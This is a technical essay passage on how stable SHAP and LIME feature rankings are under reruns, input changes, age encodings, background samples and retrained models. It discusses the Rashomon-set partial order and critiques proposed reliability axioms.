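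A user without this software can run the explanation several times. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses such runs to measure how well separated the features' scores are. The results didn't depend much on the number of runs for LIME or SHAP, although five runs overstated the separation on one dataset. Reruns also provide a baseline for other comparisons. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, two LIME runs on unchanged inputs disagreed more than runs before and after re-encoding the inputs.

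### What more sampling can cure

With more sampling, a SHAP ranking converges to the exact ranking for the chosen model, value function and background data, provided there are no ties. A LIME ranking converges to the one determined by its bins, weights and feature limit. Both rankings still depend on these choices, however many samples are used.

Some ways of making explanations more repeatable don't bring them closer to the exact scores. Hwang and colleagues found that compressing the background data into a few clusters reduces the variation between runs, but the resulting explanations can differ from those based on the full data. A user who checked only whether the ranking repeated would see this as an improvement.

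Sampling error may also account for little of the disagreement that users see. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports a variance of 0.007 between KernelSHAP runs on one model and 0.145 between different models, about twenty times as large. Unlimited sampling would remove only the variance between runs.

A verified ranking can still mislead. In the two-feature tree, $x_1$ alone guarantees the prediction but scores zero. Goldwasser and Hooker's test would usually need only a few dozen samples to verify that $x_2$ ranks first. That ranking would be correct, but verifying it would give more confidence to a reader who wrongly took it to mean that $x_2$ determined the prediction.

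## Whether a ranking survives a change of input, encoding or model

Rerunning an explanation changes only the random sample, but in practice an applicant may also correct a figure on the form, a developer may group ages into bands, or the lender may retrain its model. A ranking may survive one of these changes and not another, so calling it "stable" means little unless we say what varied and what stayed fixed. We also need to know what the reader wants explained, because some changes in the scores are correct.

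| What varies | What stays fixed | A change in scores is a fault if | It is correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| the input, slightly | model, encoding and background | the model responds smoothly but the scores jump | the prediction jumps too |
| the encoding of a feature | the person | the reader is asking about the person | the reader is asking about the number the model received |
| the background sample | the population it represents | always, because this is sampling error | never |
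| the trained model | the data and the accuracy | the reader is asking what predicts the outcome | the reader is asking about the model in use |

### Nearby inputs

In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that similar inputs ought to get similar explanations. Their measure compares the change in the scores with the change in the input, and takes the largest ratio within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$:

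$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

This is a local *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a function can change. Common methods did poorly on such measures, according to the summary in Parv Patel's *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. If a method uses random sampling, the two explanations should use the same random draws. Otherwise the numerator includes sampling noise, and dividing that noise by a tiny distance makes the ratio very large.

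Interventional SHAP inherits the model's smoothness. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. When $x$ moves to $x'$, the known features in $v(S)$ move with it and the background values stay where they are, so $v(S)$ changes by at most $L\|x - x'\|$. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such values, and a score is an average of marginal contributions, so

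$$|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')| \le 2L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The limit $L$ has to hold on the mixed inputs that SHAP creates, including the impossible ones.

A random forest has no such limit, because its output can jump wherever a tree splits. If two almost identical applicants get predictions of 0.4 and 0.7, the totals of their scores must differ by 0.3, since the reference output is the same for both. This difference counts as instability under the Lipschitz measure, but an explanation that left out the jump would be wrong about the model.

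For conditional scores to be stable, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) requires a smooth model, a continuous background distribution and conditional expectations that vary smoothly with the known values. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ is 0 or 1 and $x_2$ can be any number. Half of all people have a positive $x_2$. Of these, 90% have $x_1 = 1$, compared with 10% of everyone else. For a person with $x_1 = 1$, moving $x_2$ from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the conditional scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ from (0.3, 0.2) to (0.7, −0.2), although the prediction stays at 1 and the model doesn't use $x_2$. The scores jump because the share of people with $x_1 = 1$ drops from 90% to 10% as $x_2$ crosses zero, so the jump is a fault only if the reader wanted to know about the model.

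LIME's default bins can make its scores jump even for a simple linear model. In the earlier example, a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, with a coefficient of 10 and four bins. An applicant with a value of 4.9 gets a LIME score of about 33. At 5.1 the applicant falls in the next bin and the score is 100, although the model's output has risen by only 2. The SHAP score rises from 49 to 51.

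A ranking can be unstable even when the scores change smoothly with the input. For a model that returns the larger of its two inputs, with zeros as the reference, the SHAP scores are 0.505 and 0.495 at (1, 0.99), and 0.495 and 0.505 at (0.99, 1). Each score changes by only 0.01, but the ranking reverses. The bound above guarantees the order of two features only if their scores differ by more than $4L\|x - x'\|$, so a small change in input can reorder close scores, just as sampling error can.

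### Encodings

Developers often choose the number that represents a person's age in a model for convenience. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how such choices affect SHAP. They used 46,144 census records from Virginia to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They varied the number of bands into which they grouped age, and trained a new model made of many small decision trees for each grouping.

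With fewer bands, age had a lower average score. For some people it moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking, and where it had ranked first it often fell by three to five places. The data have only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only because the encoding gives every category of a categorical feature its own yes/no column. Moving past a dozen occupation columns is a smaller change than moving past a dozen unrelated features.

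Hwang and colleagues retrained the model each time, so these results reflect changes in both the encoding and the model. A model given only broad age bands can't use age as finely as one given exact years, so a lower score for age may be correct. But in another example they kept the model fixed, and replacing one person's exact age with the median of one of 12 bands cut the size of age's score from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first place to fifth. They warn that a firm could choose an encoding to hide from an auditor how much a model relies on age or race, and they recommend that audits cover the encoding as well as the model.

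Unlike the earlier experiments, Patel's compared SHAP with LIME on the same people and measured how much each method varies when nothing has changed. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on 1994 US census data with 12 features, then froze it. A small program in front of the forest replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. Patel used three, five or ten bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. For each of 120 people, Patel compared the explanations before and after this replacement, with LIME's own binning switched off so that it wouldn't interfere.

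A ratio above 1 in the table means age's score changed more than it did between two runs on unchanged data. The rank correlations compare the order of all 12 features.

| Age bands | KernelSHAP ratio | LIME ratio | KernelSHAP rank correlation | LIME rank correlation | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 1.7% |
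| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.8% |
| Rerun, ages unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.944 | 0% |

SHAP's score for age moved beyond its noise in all six conditions, and LIME's in only two. (The ratio of 1.0 for five bands with equal numbers is 0.99 before rounding.)

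The rankings barely changed, and the median overlap among the top three features was complete for both methods in every condition. When age was split into three equal-width bands, its rank shifted by at least one position for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME, but mostly below the top. A reader who wants a shortlist would not notice the change, but one comparing the size of age's score with that of occupation might.

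LIME's explanations differed more between ordinary runs than before and after the change of encoding. The before-and-after explanations shared the same random draws and the reruns did not, so a ratio below 1 means the encoding's effect is smaller than LIME's noise. The new encoding may still have an effect, and the ratio is not evidence that it made LIME steadier.

The ratio of 59 also makes the change look larger than it is, because KernelSHAP's noise was only about 0.0004 in probability. The median change in age's score was about two percentage points with three equal-width bands, and at most 0.6 of a point in the other conditions.

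Was SHAP wrong to respond? Patel proves that its response has a simple description. Write $q$ for the step that replaces age with the midpoint, and $B$ for the background records. For the same sample of coalitions,

$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \text{KernelSHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

Explaining a forest that receives ages rounded into bands is the same as explaining the original forest after rounding the ages of the applicant and the background records. SHAP builds its mixed inputs by taking each feature from either the applicant or a background record, so we can round the ages before or after mixing and get the same inputs. With three equal-width bands, the forest receives an age of about 29 for everyone under 41. This changes its output a little, and SHAP has to distribute that change among the features because their scores must add up to the difference between the applicant's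 output and the background average.

LIME can absorb a change in the general level of the output in its intercept, which it doesn't report as a score. That may be why changes in SHAP's scores correlated with changes in predicted probability (0.42 to 0.76), while changes in LIME's scores hardly did. Part of SHAP's sensitivity may therefore accurately reflect changes in the model's output. But LIME also fits one straight line across several age bands, which could smooth out the steps between them, and noise in its scores could hide a real effect. Patel says the experiment can't separate these explanations.

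The study covers one dataset, one feature and one model, so its figures may not carry over to others. It doesn't contradict the larger movements Hwang and colleagues reported. They described the most extreme cases among thousands of people, ranked far more columns and mostly retrained their models, whereas Patel reports medians for a frozen forest. When Patel trained a second forest on banded ages, the scores changed about twice as much as in the comparable test with the frozen forest.

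### The background sample

An interventional score is an average over background records, so two samples from the same population give different scores. Rerunning the explanation with the same records can't reveal this sampling error.

If half the population has neither income nor savings and the other half has income but no savings, savings ranks first for the loan applicant discussed earlier, with 15 points to income's 10. In a sample of ten records, income ranks first instead whenever seven or more have no income, which happens about 17% of the time. With 40 records, the number Patel used, the chance that income ranks first is about 2%.

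Some users save time by replacing the background with a few cluster centres. For the earlier model $x^2 - x$, with background values spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the correct score at $x = 1$ is −0.75. If a single centre at 0 replaces the whole background, the score is 0 on every run. This can produce the steadier but shifted scores that Hwang and colleagues found in their 2026 study of reruns. Cluster centres also cause a problem with categories. Patel avoided them because the average of two occupation codes isn't an occupation, so the forest would have received inputs without a valid occupation.

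The scores should change when an analyst deliberately uses a different population, such as accepted applicants instead of all applicants, because the question has changed.

### Models that fit equally well

Retraining a model with a new random seed may leave its accuracy the same and still reorder its features. The main reason is correlation. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. A model with coefficients $1 + t$ and $1 - t$ makes an error of $t(x_1 - x_2)$, whose mean square is

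$$2t^2(1 - \rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.98$ and $t = 0.5$, the coefficients are 1.5 and 0.5, but the error is only 0.01, or 0.25% of the outcome's variance. If the features were independent, the same coefficients would leave 25% of the variance unexplained. A model with coefficients of 0.5 and 1.5 fits the training data about equally well, so small chance differences in training determine which of the two models results. For a person with both features equal to 1, those differences also determine which feature ranks first.

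*The Attribution Impossibility* measured how often correlated features swap rank across 50 boosted-tree models trained on breast cancer data. Worst perimeter and worst area, two measures of the size of cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time, close to a coin toss. For three other pairs, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, the rates were 28%, 36% and 42%. Earlier publications had presented all four orders as stable. Each published ranking may be right about its own model, but another team that trains the same kind of model on the same data may well get a different ranking.

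SHAP rankings vary less between training seeds for some kinds of model than for others. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings over whole datasets for 190 pairs of training seeds. The overlap between the top five features, measured as in the S-LIME experiments, averaged 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a basic neural network. Two lists that share three of their five features score 0.43, so the neural network's lists shared fewer than three on average.

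The average overlap between different kinds of model was 0.44, although their accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. Their full rankings correlated at 0.83 or more because most of the 47 features hardly mattered in any of the models. A high correlation over a long list can therefore hide disagreement about the few features that people read.

A single ranking of correlated features is therefore hard to justify. If half of the good models rank $x_1$ first and half rank $x_2$ first, a ranking that matches each model will change with the seed. Using one fixed ranking avoids this but is wrong for half of the models. The remaining option is to leave the two features unranked.

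Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, turned that option into a method. They consider every model $h$ of a chosen kind whose error on the data is at most $\varepsilon$, a collection known as the *Rashomon set*. They first drop any feature whose score is positive in some of these models and negative in others. Then they say that feature $j$ matters at least as much as feature $i$ only if

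$$|\phi_i(h, x)| \le |\phi_j(h, x)| \quad \text{for every good model } h$$

The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that does not order some pairs. In the example above, if we allow an extra error of 0.01, $t$ can take any value from −0.5 to 0.5, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay unranked.

There may be infinitely many good models, but for some kinds of model one can check them all without listing them. For linear models, the coefficients of the good models fill an ellipsoid and the scores are linear in the coefficients, so a formula gives the largest and smallest gap between two scores. For random forests, Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider all the forests that use at least $m$ of them. Because a forest's SHAP scores are the averages of its trees' scores, the lowest score a feature can get is the average of its $m$ lowest scores from single trees.

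Five neural networks trained on simulated data, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play exactly the same role, illustrate the need for this. At an input where the two features are equal, four of the networks ranked $x_2$ first, while the fifth, the second most accurate, ranked $x_1$ first. Averaging the networks gave scores of 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, an order with no basis in the data. The partial order kept only the ranking that all five networks agreed on, which placed both features above $x_3$. It dropped $x_4$, an irrelevant feature, because the networks disagreed about the sign of its attribution.

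Laberge and colleagues counted a house-price model as good if its error was within $200 of the smallest. For the third most expensive house, overall quality ranked as the most important feature in every good model. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage had a clearly negative score in the best-fitting model but a positive one in other good models, so that feature was dropped from the explanation. The researchers had already removed one feature from each strongly correlated pair because they expected such pairs to cause disagreement between models. With those features left in, fewer statements would probably have held across all the good models.

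They also imitated COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and compared a Black defendant with a white one, this time using Integrated Gradients. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the Black defendant's higher predicted risk. Race had the opposite sign in some models whose loss was within 2% of the minimum, though age ranked first in all of them. An auditor who examined only one model could have drawn a firm conclusion about race that equally plausible models don't support. The result is weak evidence about COMPAS itself, which uses many more factors.

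Unanimity is a demanding standard, since one odd model within the tolerance is enough to rule out a statement. The result also depends on $\varepsilon$ and on which kinds of model are allowed. The method is of limited use to a refused applicant, because the lender used one particular model and it doesn't help to learn that the reasons would have been different under another. A biologist looking for genes worth studying has much more reason to require that good models agree.

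### The reliability axioms

Sengupta and colleagues propose four axioms meant to cover all these kinds of stability. Explanations should change little when the input contains small errors, treat duplicate features consistently, change smoothly as the model changes, and change little when the population shifts slightly. They measure reliability as $1/(1 + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the scores before and after a change, so a perfectly stable explanation gets 1.

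Three of the axioms are weaker than they seem. The first assumes that the scores satisfy a Lipschitz bound, which immediately implies stability under small errors. The fourth makes the same assumption to cover shifts in the population. The third, as written, requires the reliability measure to approach 1 whenever $\Delta$ approaches 0, which the formula $1/(1 + \Delta)$ guarantees for every explainer, however erratic.

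The second axiom concerns a feature $x_j$ that starts as a mixture of another feature, $x_i$, and unrelated noise. As the noise shrinks and $x_j$ becomes a copy of $x_i$, their scores must converge. Sengupta and colleagues say that exact SHAP violates this axiom. Their example is the model $h(x_i) + h(x_j) + \lambda x_i x_j$, where $h$ is a smooth function, but it doesn't show a violation. The model treats the two features identically, and with only two features, the difference between their Shapley values is $v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\})$. This difference goes to zero as the features merge, because knowing one comes to mean the same as knowing the other.

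In other examples, the result depends on how one reads the axiom. In the earlier example of $f = x_1$ with two yes/no features that always agree, the conditional scores were 0.25 and 0.25, and the interventional scores were 0.5 and 0. If copies must get equal scores, the conditional version passes. The interventional version fails, but only because it correctly gives a score of 0 to $x_2$, which the model ignores.

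The axiom's formula instead deletes the copy's score and compares what is left with the explanation of a model that never had the copy, in which $x_1$ scores 0.5. Under this test, the conditional version fails, with 0.25, and the interventional version passes. Adding the two scores together instead of deleting one would make both versions pass. So whether SHAP violates the axiom depends on which value function is used and how the axiom is read.

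Sengupta and colleagues' own method, MCIR, is the only one in the paper's comparison that satisfies all four axioms. Its reported drift is exactly zero in every test "by construction". But if a method's scores don't move at all when noise changes the input, they don't depend on the input, at least for inputs close to the original. Other benchmark results are also odd. SHAP has a reported drift of −0.29 in one test, although a distance can't be negative. On brain recordings, random scores are rated as steadier over time than SHAP's.

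The paper also tests an explainer that always returns the same scores. It gets a perfect 1 for reliability, but the features it ranks highest have no predictive value. A gradient-based method gets only 0.21 for reliability over time, but its top features explain 87% of the variance. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, though the gradient-based method's results cast doubt on whether it is necessary.

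A ranking that never changes is perfectly stable but provides no information about the model. Raskutti and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a conclusion about a feature is stable but concerns the wrong kind of relevance. A stability test should therefore also include a change that ought to alter the ranking. If the lender swaps the roles of income and savings in the loan formula, the two features' scores should swap too, and an explainer that still ranks income first has failed.
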